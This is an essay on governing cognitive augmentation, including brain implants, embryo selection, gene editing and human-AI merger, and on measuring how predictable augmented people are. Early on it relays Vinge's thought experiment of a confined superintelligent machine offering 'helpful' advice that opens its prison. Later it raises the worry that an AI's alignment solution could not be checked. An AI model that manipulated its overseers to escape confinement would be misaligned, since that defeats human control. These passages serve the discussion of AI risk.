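# Could cognitive augmentation be governed so that augmented humans stay predictable?

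## What cognitive augmentation is and why predictability matters

Cognitive augmentation, which many writers call enhancement, is any intervention that improves a person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide. This includes notebooks and coffee, but the proposals that worry people go much further. They include implanting electrodes in the brain, choosing embryos for their genes, running a copy of a brain on a computer, and relying on AI systems so constantly that it becomes hard to tell whether the person or the AI is doing the thinking.

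People usually call it a merger when a person and an AI system are coupled so closely that they act as one decision-maker. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, reports that people in Silicon Valley use "the Merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Someone without an implant who puts every decision to an AI assistant and does whatever it recommends has also merged with it, at least from the point of view of a neighbour trying to predict what they will do.

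### Why AI comes into it

Much of the present interest in making people smarter comes from worry about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good explained why it might arrive quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat humans at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Alignment researchers try to meet a similar condition by making AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

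In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued against relying on confinement or strict rules to control a machine much smarter than people. He compared confinement to being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful" advice that happened to open the door. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the latter. These thought experiments from 1993 prove little about any actual system, but they show why someone might try to improve human abilities instead of holding back the machine. Advocates of augmentation take this approach so that people can solve alignment, or at least keep up with systems they could not otherwise follow.

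The wish to raise people's abilities with machines is older than this worry. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces it to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a very close coupling between humans and computers. Humans would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, computers would do the routine work, and the user would think with the machine as one does with a colleague. Two years later Douglas Engelbart described a trained person, together with the language, tools and methods that person uses, as a single system to be improved. His work led to his 1968 demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and live text editing. In 1993 Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and presented it as an alternative to AI for reaching superhuman intelligence. He thought it was probably easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.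 He reckoned that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

### The five routes in late 2026

AI assistants are the form of cognitive augmentation that most people have already started using. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system drafts, calculates or searches. Assistants called agents can also carry out the task on a computer by themselves. Whether a person and an AI think better together than either would alone depends on the task. Tong's review of the evidence finds that people working with AI tend to gain when they create content or formulate problems, but tend to do worse than the AI alone in judgement and decision tasks. So assistants seem to improve what people can produce more reliably than how well they decide. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online essay by an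 advocate of genetic enhancement, dismisses language models with one word, "no", but its standard is a method that creates people far brighter than anyone now alive.

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Neuralink's device reads signals from the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the cortex. The electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software works out which movement the person is trying to make and turns it into a command, such as moving a cursor. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first person to receive the implant, in January 2024. Two years later the company had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026),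 and its trials now cover lost speech as well as paralysis.

In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink, which by then counted more than 30 participants, begin a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. This one is for people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the implant remains experimental and that permission for a trial is not approval of the device. Silverman also notes that the implant gives people another way to work a computer but does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

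China is ahead on approvals. On 13 March 2026 its regulator cleared NEO, a coin-sized implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle Technology, and surgeons fitted the first commercial patient in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain without piercing the tissue, and the decoded signal drives a glove that closes the wearer's hand. Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*, relaying the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the implant is intended for adults aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp things because of a spinal injury in the neck. It reports that 36 procedures were done before approval and that every patient's grip improved to some extent. The product's official description includes the words "Hand Motor Augmentation", although the implant restores part of an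 ability the patient has lost.

The implants in use still restore lost function and do not raise normal ability, with one possible minor exception. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that cursor control through its implant had reached 11.32 bits per second, a measure of how quickly a person can select targets on a screen, and said that most able-bodied people do worse. Its own figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse is 8 to 10. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) notes in a Kannada-language report that nobody has independently checked the comparison. Even if the comparison is accurate, it shows only faster cursor control, with no change in the user's memory or judgement.

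A prototype that Neuralink described the same month comes closer to merger. A man who has lost his speech thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent built on Grok, the AI model from Musk's xAI, carries it out on his computer (Tesla Mag, *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*). That is a large gain for him, though for a healthy person it would replace typing. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) discusses invasive "enhancement BCIs" meant to improve cognition itself, but none of the devices described here is an enhancement BCI in that sense.

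Genetic selection affects the next generation. IVF often produces several embryos. A testing company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which estimates a future trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering any genes. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, sells such a service, including predictions of intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* features a patient who paid the company about $10,000 and said her aim was a healthy child.

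The gain in intelligence from selecting embryos by this kind of score is disputed. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) summarises the company's own whitepaper, which puts the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos at 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five. Parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from testing is half that gap, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points respectively.

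The new numbers are consistent with each other. Ten random draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average and five draws about 2.3, so both of the company's gaps imply that the score has a standard deviation of roughly 4.6 IQ points among sibling embryos. But their accuracy depends on whether the score predicts as well as Nucleus says it does, accounting for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Even if that is right, about four fifths of the variance comes from elsewhere, and the embryo with the top score will often not be the one that would have grown up cleverest. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that doctors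 should not yet use polygenic screening.

Editing would be more ambitious because it changes the DNA instead of choosing among genomes produced by chance. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes making a cell that carries a large number of favourable variants and growing a child from it. The essay estimates that if a genetic score explains a ninth of the variance in IQ, raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by a third as many, or about 50 points. This extends a relationship measured among ordinary people to genomes that no one has ever had, so I read it as more of an ambition than a forecast.

 

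According to the essay, the main obstacle is that a new cell also needs the right chemical settings for switching its genes on and off, and how to produce them is still unsolved. Even if that were solved, any resulting child would take years to grow up.

A brain-to-brain link would read signals from neurons in one person's brain and write them into neurons in another's. It could carry more than speech does, with less delay, and might convey things that people struggle to put into words. According to the same essay, present electrodes kill more neurons than they record from and do not carry the two-way signalling of a natural synapse. Current implants also offer fewer than 10,000 connections, while usefully connecting distant parts of a single brain would probably take over a million. Linking two people might need a hundredth of that, so the essay argues that it is worth trying, but that the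 pair would probably not be much better at hard problems. The Neuralink and NEO implants only read signals.

Brain emulation is the most speculative route. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, work out how its neurons behave, and run a simulation accurate enough to think and act as that person would. They could then speed it up, copy it, inspect its workings or test changes to it. One obstacle, according to the essay, is that scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in under a second but know little about the processes that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. A partly successful emulation could also be dangerous, because it might give AI developers a major advance and because its size would not be limited by a skull.

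### The question

Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be safer than building a machine from scratch, but by the end of his essay he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers had remarked that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a machine might turn out gentler. He used "singularity" to mean a point at which existing models of the world stop working, and he counted augmented humans among the ways of reaching it. If he was right, people who choose augmentation because they fear an unpredictable machine could make humans unpredictable.

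When a homeowner hires a builder to extend her house, she pays a deposit before she sees any work, and he buys materials before he receives the rest of the money. Both are willing to sign because each has a rough idea of what the other wants, how the other would react to a delay, and what a court would do if one of them walked away. Drivers at a junction and jurors in a closed room rely on the same rough foresight. If the builder were vastly more intelligent than the owner, or acted on the advice of a system that was, she might have no idea why he wanted a certain clause or what he would do with it in a year's time. She might then sensibly refuse a deal that would have been good for them both.

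Predictability is how well an observer with ordinary information can forecast what a person will do, including whether that person will keep agreements and follow norms. The observer does not need to understand the person's reasoning. For example, people sign contracts with banks and insurers that have far more expertise and resources than they do, and they mostly know what to expect.

Whether rules could keep augmented people predictable depends on three questions. The first is whether augmentation would make people less predictable. No strongly augmented adults exist to observe, so the evidence has to come from weaker cases, such as implant patients, heavy users of AI, and existing differences in ability between people. The second is whether a loss of predictability would matter, or whether courts, reputation and habit would compensate for it, as they do with banks. The third is whether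 rules could prevent the loss, and the answer varies greatly with the type of augmentation. An implant needs a medical regulator's approval before a surgeon can fit it outside a trial, whereas a person can merge with an AI assistant by using it a little more each month, without asking anybody.

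## What the enhancement is meant to achieve

A regulator needs to know what an enhancement programme is for before judging it, because the purpose determines how many people would have to take part, how much their abilities would have to rise, and how soon. Some advocates want humanity as a whole to keep pace with AI, which would mean greatly enhancing a very large number of people. Others want a much smaller number of exceptional researchers who could work out how to make AI safe.

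### Keeping pace with AI

Elon Musk has presented Neuralink from the start as a way for people to compete with AI. Contrary Research, which publishes company reports for investors, traces his interest to a fear he was voicing by 2014, that machine intelligence would outpace people. He took the idea of a "neural lace" from Iain M. Banks's science fiction and imagined an interface that could carry enough information each second for people and computers to communicate directly. Olson reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) that in January 2026 Musk described higher production of the implants as a way to help humans keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry.

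Keeping humanity in step with AI would take hundreds of millions of implants. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI by October 2026, counting every company's trials. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that on the last day of 2025 Musk promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery within the year. But a healthy person has much less reason than a paralysed one to accept brain surgery.

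Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for a similar goal on different grounds in a 2017 essay, also called *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so humans and AI should be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the bad case, humans would be a "biological bootloader", named after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He thought the merge could come through electrodes or through close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun, because what people did was determined by their phones and what they thought by search engines.

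Altman added that no one person understood the algorithms behind all this any more, and that he found them very hard to resist. That is a problem for anyone who wants merged people to stay predictable, because if your neighbour does what a system recommends and nobody can forecast the system, knowing your neighbour well will not help you much in predicting what they do.

Altman has since co-founded a company named after the idea. Merge Labs grew out of Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that used ultrasound to image the brain. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and says that it is developing interfaces with much higher bandwidth. OpenAI invested in the first funding round but did not disclose the amount. The whole round raised $252 million, according to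 a Bloomberg figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, and TechInformed reports a valuation of roughly $850 million.

Accounts differ on whether Altman invested his own money. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Financial Times report from the previous August that he would not invest, while Infobae lists him among the participants in the round. OpenAI says only that he is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Either way, OpenAI now has a stake in a company that its chief executive helped start, and so a financial interest in merging humans with AI.

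Ultrasound matters to the keeping-pace proposal because it might remove the need for surgery. According to Infobae, the method bounces high-frequency sound off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show the speed and direction of blood flow, which in the brain closely follows the activity of neurons. In tests with Los Angeles medical centres, the Forest team detected brain signals linked to hearing in people with brain injuries. A device that worked through the skull could reach far more people than an implant. But Merge Labs has not said what it will offer, and detecting that someone is hearing a sound falls far short of helping them think.

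Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. His plan assumes that an implant will one day be safe and useful for a healthy child, which no trial has tested. If some children had such implants, other parents might feel pressure to do the same for theirs.

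Keeping pace with AI makes sense as a goal only if nearly everyone can do it. If only ten thousand people managed it, the other eight billion would have to contend with them as well as the machines. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects a similar outcome, arguing that the technology's wealthy backers would never let the masses join them. That is a guess about their motives, but cost alone might exclude most people for years.

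### Bandwidth, and who does the thinking

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted a merger of humans and AI for decades, gave a simple version of the bandwidth case in September 2026. In his view, phones and other external devices slow people's access to the full power of AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. He had just become an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to put nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a headset. The headset on display was a non-working mock-up.

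Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, think a faster connection to the brain doesn't address the difficulty. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that screens already deliver information straight to the brain, and that the visual cortex is very good at taking in words. To beat reading, an interface would have to leave the user knowing the material, which means connecting it to their existing beliefs and skills. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still far from working out the "data format" in which a brain holds beliefs and skills.

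Getting information out of the brain is easier, but keyboards and mice are hard to beat there too. The best recent evidence comes from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has a speech implant developed at the University of California, Davis. In a June 2026 study he averaged 56 words a minute, against about 6 with a head-controlled keyboard, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. This is an enormous gain for Harrell, who used the system independently every day for two years, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). But a healthy person who switched to it would talk at about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words a minute.

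Speech implants are improving fast. A 2023 study with another participant reported errors in 23.8% of words, and the 2026 study reported under 1% on a copying task, though the test conditions differed. But their target is ordinary speech, which healthy people already have.

An interface that did some of the thinking would avoid this objection, since its value would not depend on how quickly words went in or out. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* explains that nobody has a design for one because programmers do not know how to write code that processes the brain's signals in a way that is useful to the brain. I think the bandwidth argument holds for the devices companies are building now, but it does not rule out that a very different device could do better.

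Even a device that worked might not help for long. *We have to Upgrade*, an online post from 2023, argued that humans must augment themselves before they lose control of AI. The researcher Carl Shulman replied beneath the post that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. He argued that AI research would keep improving the machine half of the hybrid while the human half stayed much the same, until the whole was basically an AI system.

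Suppose, for illustration, that a person and an AI contribute equally to their joint work, and that the AI's contribution then doubles every year while the person's stays the same. After five years the AI contributes 32 times as much as the person, who supplies one part in 33 of the total. Contributions to thinking do not add up this neatly, though. The person might also keep a veto however little they contributed, but it would be worth little if they could not follow what they were approving.

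Another reply to the same post mentions a theory that each kind of work passes through three periods. At first people outperform AI, then people working with AI outperform AI alone, and finally the person adds nothing. Tong found that people working with AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, which suggests that some work may already have reached the last period. A merged person would most need to contribute to these same tasks.

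So merger is not much of an alternative to alignment. If the AI is untrustworthy, giving it access to people's brains makes matters worse, and Shulman doubted that anyone should want this. If it is trustworthy, he thought, it would understand people well enough through speech. It could also help to develop better enhancements, such as brain emulation, once the dangerous period was over. Before then, he saw enhancement as useful for helping people make better early decisions about AI.

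### A group of exceptional researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance people even though they call the attempt to keep up with AI doomed. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that present researchers are not good enough at telling a real solution from one that only seems right. It compares them to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely believing that you know, but alchemists could not tell the difference. Alchemists could survive their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would be fatal.

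They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. These people would still make plenty of mistakes but would know how much confidence their ideas deserved. The evidence offered for this is thin. Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking, but one success cannot show that more intelligence generally makes people less overconfident.

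Yudkowsky and Soares reject asking an AI to solve alignment, partly because nobody could tell whether its answer was safe. Ordinary researchers might have the same trouble checking an answer from somebody much cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would have better grounds for trusting an enhanced person, because that person would still have human motives. They also propose safeguards on who takes part and how fast enhancement proceeds.

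The plan also requires AI development to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies six years from now and would probably need years or decades. They regard enhancement as one very uncertain option among several for a world that has already halted AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, adds that enhanced researchers who failed at alignment might still design better treaties, or speed up medicine and science so much that people felt less need to rush towards superhuman AI.

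It is unclear how many researchers this would take. Yudkowsky and Soares write at one point of a "crack team" and at another of "a large number of upgraded researchers". A regulator could watch a team closely, but a large number of researchers would be more like a new profession.

### Seven standard deviations

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a more definite goal, which is to have many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average.

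A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so seven standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average, and about one in a trillion is more than seven. With some eight billion people alive, there is roughly a one in a hundred chance that even one of them is more than seven standard deviations above average.

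No test can measure an IQ of 205, because test-makers have nobody at that level to calibrate against. The number comes from extending the bell curve far beyond the scores of the people tested. Nobody knows whether a person with that IQ would be as far beyond Einstein as we'd expect from the number, or what else about them would be unusual.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his estimates are speculative, and says repeatedly when introducing his summary table that he made up the numbers. His preferred method, genetic engineering of future children, falls short of the target IQ of 205. The gain of about 50 points in his worked example would take an otherwise average child to 150, which is less than halfway from 100 to the target. Reaching it would need much stronger selection or parents who were already extraordinary. For adults, his optimistic upper limit for gene editing is a gain of two or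 three standard deviations.

### How long it would take

A genetically enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, as one reader points out in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026). The technology must be developed first, and an optimistic estimate in the comments on his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years. On these estimates, a programme that started now would produce its first researchers in 25 to 35 years, between about 2051 and 2061.

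Another commenter there guesses about 50 years, reasoning that doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before trying anything stronger. Treating adults would avoid the wait, but Shulman doubted it would achieve much, because many differences in ability between people arise while the brain is first developing.

AI may not take nearly as long. *We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023, with wide margins, that people would need about 15 years to upgrade themselves and had about six before they lost control of AI. More than three years later, no implant raises a healthy person's ability to think, so 15 years does not look too pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. The commenter who guessed 50 years for enhancement expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual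 work, in 5 to 20 years.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within 10 years and a substantial chance of taking many decades. In *New cause area* he argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come within 15 years. People might delay AGI but would still need a way to escape the danger, so having enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research as a long bet, but the benefit depends on either AI arriving slowly or a pause succeeding.

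### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Even if there is enough time, smarter people could make the danger worse, for instance by going to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen has written an essay on each side of the question. In the essays' titles, HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AI wipes out humanity.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he applies the reversal test from philosophy. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if present intelligence were exactly the safest level, so an increase would probably help. His second essay contains a good reply: laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

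A better argument is that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, someone who just wants to build AGI can try, fail and try again, but people who want the first AGI to be safe may get only one attempt, so they have to rely on theory. If that is right, greater intelligence should help people who are trying to build AGI safely more than those who are reckless about it.

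He also expects smarter people to create enough wealth and medical progress to weaken the case for building AGI at all. Smarter heads of AI labs might see the danger for themselves. Others would find it harder to carry on if many people who were obviously smarter than them kept telling them to stop.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the opposing reasons. Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe all of them as stated, though some give him real pause. He assumes that anybody can get the enhancement and that it adds perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, much less than his seven standard deviations.

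The most worrying reason is that cleverer people would speed up research into new ways of building AI, which depends on difficult ideas. This research can run on ordinary computers, which makes it hard for a regulator to detect. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger and waiting for politicians and the public to absorb it, and geniuses would not make them absorb it faster. The large AI companies could also offer the new geniuses money and status, and might hurry their own work for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them.

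Alignment might gain less from the same people. AI developers can run many experiments at once and see which work. According to Benson-Tilsen, alignment researchers cannot yet study the systems that matter most, and they need patience and humility as well as technical skill. He suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely clever people, while AI development also benefits from people who are only somewhat cleverer. If so, the modest gains that embryo selection might offer would help AI development more than alignment.

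His list includes a version of the worry about predictability. Enhanced people would be unlike anyone society has experience of. Others would find it harder to pass values on to them, understand what they were doing, or tell when they were mistaken or lying. The first cohort might stick together and share one another's errors. Being the cleverest people around might also make them too confident about when to break the rules.

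Intelligence may not bring the judgement that the argument relies on. One commenter, who puts his own IQ at 145, estimates that millions of people are cleverer than he is, and observes that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This evidence is informal, and it ignores people who have considered the risk and disagree with him. But if he is right about the danger, and intelligence brought good strategic judgement, more of those people should have noticed it.

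Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to reduce the risk, though he says he is not sure. I think his lists favour enhancement only if AI development has already stopped. Otherwise, money and prestige would draw enhanced people towards building AI, as they draw clever people now. A halt would give alignment researchers time to catch up, but regulators would still have to find the small projects that run on ordinary computers.

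The table sets out what each purpose would require.

| Purpose | Number of people | Degree of change | Governance problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping pace with AI (Musk, Altman) | Nearly everyone | Very large, and rising as AI improves | Predicting a person comes to mean predicting the AI they depend on |
| Solving alignment during a halt (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A team, or a larger body of researchers | One or two steps beyond Einstein | Ordinary people must choose and oversee researchers whose work they may be unable to check |
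| Creating many geniuses through open access (Benson-Tilsen) | As many as parents choose to have | 30 to 50 IQ points, with seven standard deviations as the ultimate target | Nobody controls what the children go on to do, and the effects appear only after decades |

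## How to define and measure predictability

It is sometimes possible to predict what a person will achieve without being able to predict how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he could not predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. His best guess would be the strongest move he could find himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. But he would confidently expect Kasparov to beat that grandmaster, because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is very good at chess. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can count on arriving even though she can't predict any of the turns.

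An observer might try to forecast a person's next act, their values, their abilities, or whether they will keep their agreements. The next act usually matters least to other people. A homeowner who hires a builder needs to know that he wants to be paid and to keep his good name, that he can build an extension that stays up, and that he will finish the job after taking her deposit. She doesn't care which wall he starts with. Drivers at a junction do have to know what the other car will do in the next two seconds, but the rules of the road determine most of that.

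Values are easier to know in chess than elsewhere because the game fixes what Kasparov is trying to achieve, whereas no rules fix the aims of an augmented person. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's essay by comparing Kasparov to a thermostat. A record of success is enough to predict what either will achieve, even if you don't know how they work. Most people choose a builder this way. But if an augmentation has changed what a person wants, their earlier record is weaker evidence of what they will do.

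We can measure ability without understanding it. Chess ratings, for example, depend only on a player's results and their opponents' ratings. According to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, an adult beginner rates about 600, a club player 1400, a human champion 2800 and a computer 3200 or more. Under the usual formula, a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score ten points out of eleven, so a spectator who understands none of the moves can still forecast the result from the ratings.

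Augmented people have no such scale, and what they can do is not confined to one game. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when an observer can't hold its possible strategies in mind, and so can't say sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program's moves are uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. An augmented builder's actions aren't limited to one domain, so the homeowner may know that he can build but not that he can also find a loophole her lawyer missed.

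Predicting that Kasparov will win at chess doesn't help someone who is playing him for money. Similarly, knowing that a very able person will get what they want is little comfort if your own interests are in the way. This is why agreements matter so much. If a homeowner can rely on a builder to keep his agreements, she can deal with him without knowing much about his values or the limits of his abilities, as people do with banks.

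### How people predict one another now

To guess how a colleague will take bad news, you imagine hearing it yourself. In a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why this works among humans. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene. Only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, so the organ would hardly ever work and natural selection could not favour it. Complex machinery, including that of the mind, therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. People differ in the details but share the same basic emotions, so an observer's own brain is a reasonable model of someone else's. Yudkowsky warned that this method fails for AI, which need not have any of the same machinery.

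Augmentation threatens this way of predicting people more than it threatens any other, but the size of the threat depends heavily on the route. The chapter treats the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein as a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. By that reasoning, a child from a selected embryo should have the usual human feelings, and other people could still imagine being in that child's place. They would have more trouble doing this with someone who has merged with an AI system, because part of that decision-maker never had human feelings. A brain emulation would start with all the usual human feelings but could gradually lose them as it was edited.

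People also keep trying to predict others by imagining themselves in their place, even after this has stopped working. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every part of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it could only be in one place and do one thing at a time. An augmented person would still have a human face, so observers would probably be even slower to notice that their predictions were wrong.

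The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method that depends less on similarity. *Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015) explains that the observer works out what a creature ought to believe given its situation, what it ought to want given its needs, and what it would then be rational to do. This lets us predict that a squirrel will run up a tree when a dog barks, without knowing what it is like to be a squirrel. The method could also work for augmented people, perhaps better than for the rest of us if they reason more consistently. But while we know roughly what a squirrel has noticed, it is much harder to know what a far more intelligent person has inferred from the evidence, or which options they have seen.

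Even among ordinary people, the method struggles with abstract beliefs. Huebner (2013), reviewing the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping*, gives beliefs about democracy and racial equality as examples. Many combinations of beliefs and desires could lie behind the same act, so watching somebody rarely settles what they think. People often manage without knowing, because, as *The Folk Psychological Spiral* points out, they also predict and explain one another by personality, habit and social practice, without considering beliefs. For example, you know what a bank clerk will do with a cheque even if you have never seen that clerk.

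Zawidzki thinks that people can interpret one another because they train each other, through imitation, teaching, shared stories and the enforcement of norms, to notice similar things and draw similar conclusions. Elsewhere Zawidzki writes that the concepts people use to describe their own thinking help turn those people into "more predictable cognitive objects".

McGeer holds a similar view, which she calls regulative, and explains it with chess. As a beginner improves, she and the other players start to understand each other's moves, because they have all trained themselves on the same rules and strategies. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she objects rather than working out a new theory of rooks, and one of them has to back down. McGeer thinks everyday life works in much the same way. When people behave oddly, we ask them for an explanation or an excuse, and if it isn't good enough,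 we expect them to do better.

Huebner, a sympathetic critic of this view, thinks its core is probably true but finds the arguments hard to assess as claims about how the mind works. He suspects that plain reward and punishment, to which other animals also respond, explains more than Zawidzki allows. Zawidzki (2026), in the abstract of a keynote talk, names bootstrapping as the main challenge, because people would seem to need some grasp of one another's minds before they could start shaping them. This is less of a problem for augmented people, since they would be born into a society that already has norms.

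If people can predict one another only because they are alike, a government can do little except limit how different they become. But if much of that predictability comes from training and correction, a government could also require augmented people to use standard contracts, give reasons for their decisions and answer complaints, subject to any right they have not to be readable.

This has two limits. First, norms could make it predictable that someone will keep an agreement without making their next act predictable. Similarly, the rules of chess stop Kasparov from making illegal moves but don't help a beginner foresee his legal ones. Second, McGeer's practice needs both sides to accept correction. When two people disagree about which of them has gone wrong, they have to argue it out, and someone much cleverer might win every such argument, including those they ought to lose.

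### A score for forecasts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, gives a simple measure of predictability. An observer states the probability that something will happen, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

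Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her builder will cooperate on each occasion, and he does cooperate 80% of the time. Her squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, when he cooperates and 0.8², or 0.64, when he doesn't. Her average squared error is therefore 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16.

After his augmentation, the builder cooperates only half the time. The homeowner doesn't know this and keeps predicting 0.8, so her average score rises to 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. Eventually she learns from experience and predicts 0.5 instead, which lowers her score to 0.25.

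In general, if the observer's forecast is *f* and the true rate is *p*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The (*f* − *p*)² part comes from having the wrong picture of the person, and the *p*(1 − *p*) part comes from how variable the person is. Before the augmentation these were 0 and 0.16, and just after it they were 0.09 and 0.25. Half of the rise of 0.18 therefore came from more variable behaviour, and the other half came from an outdated picture of the person, which is the only part that time can correct.

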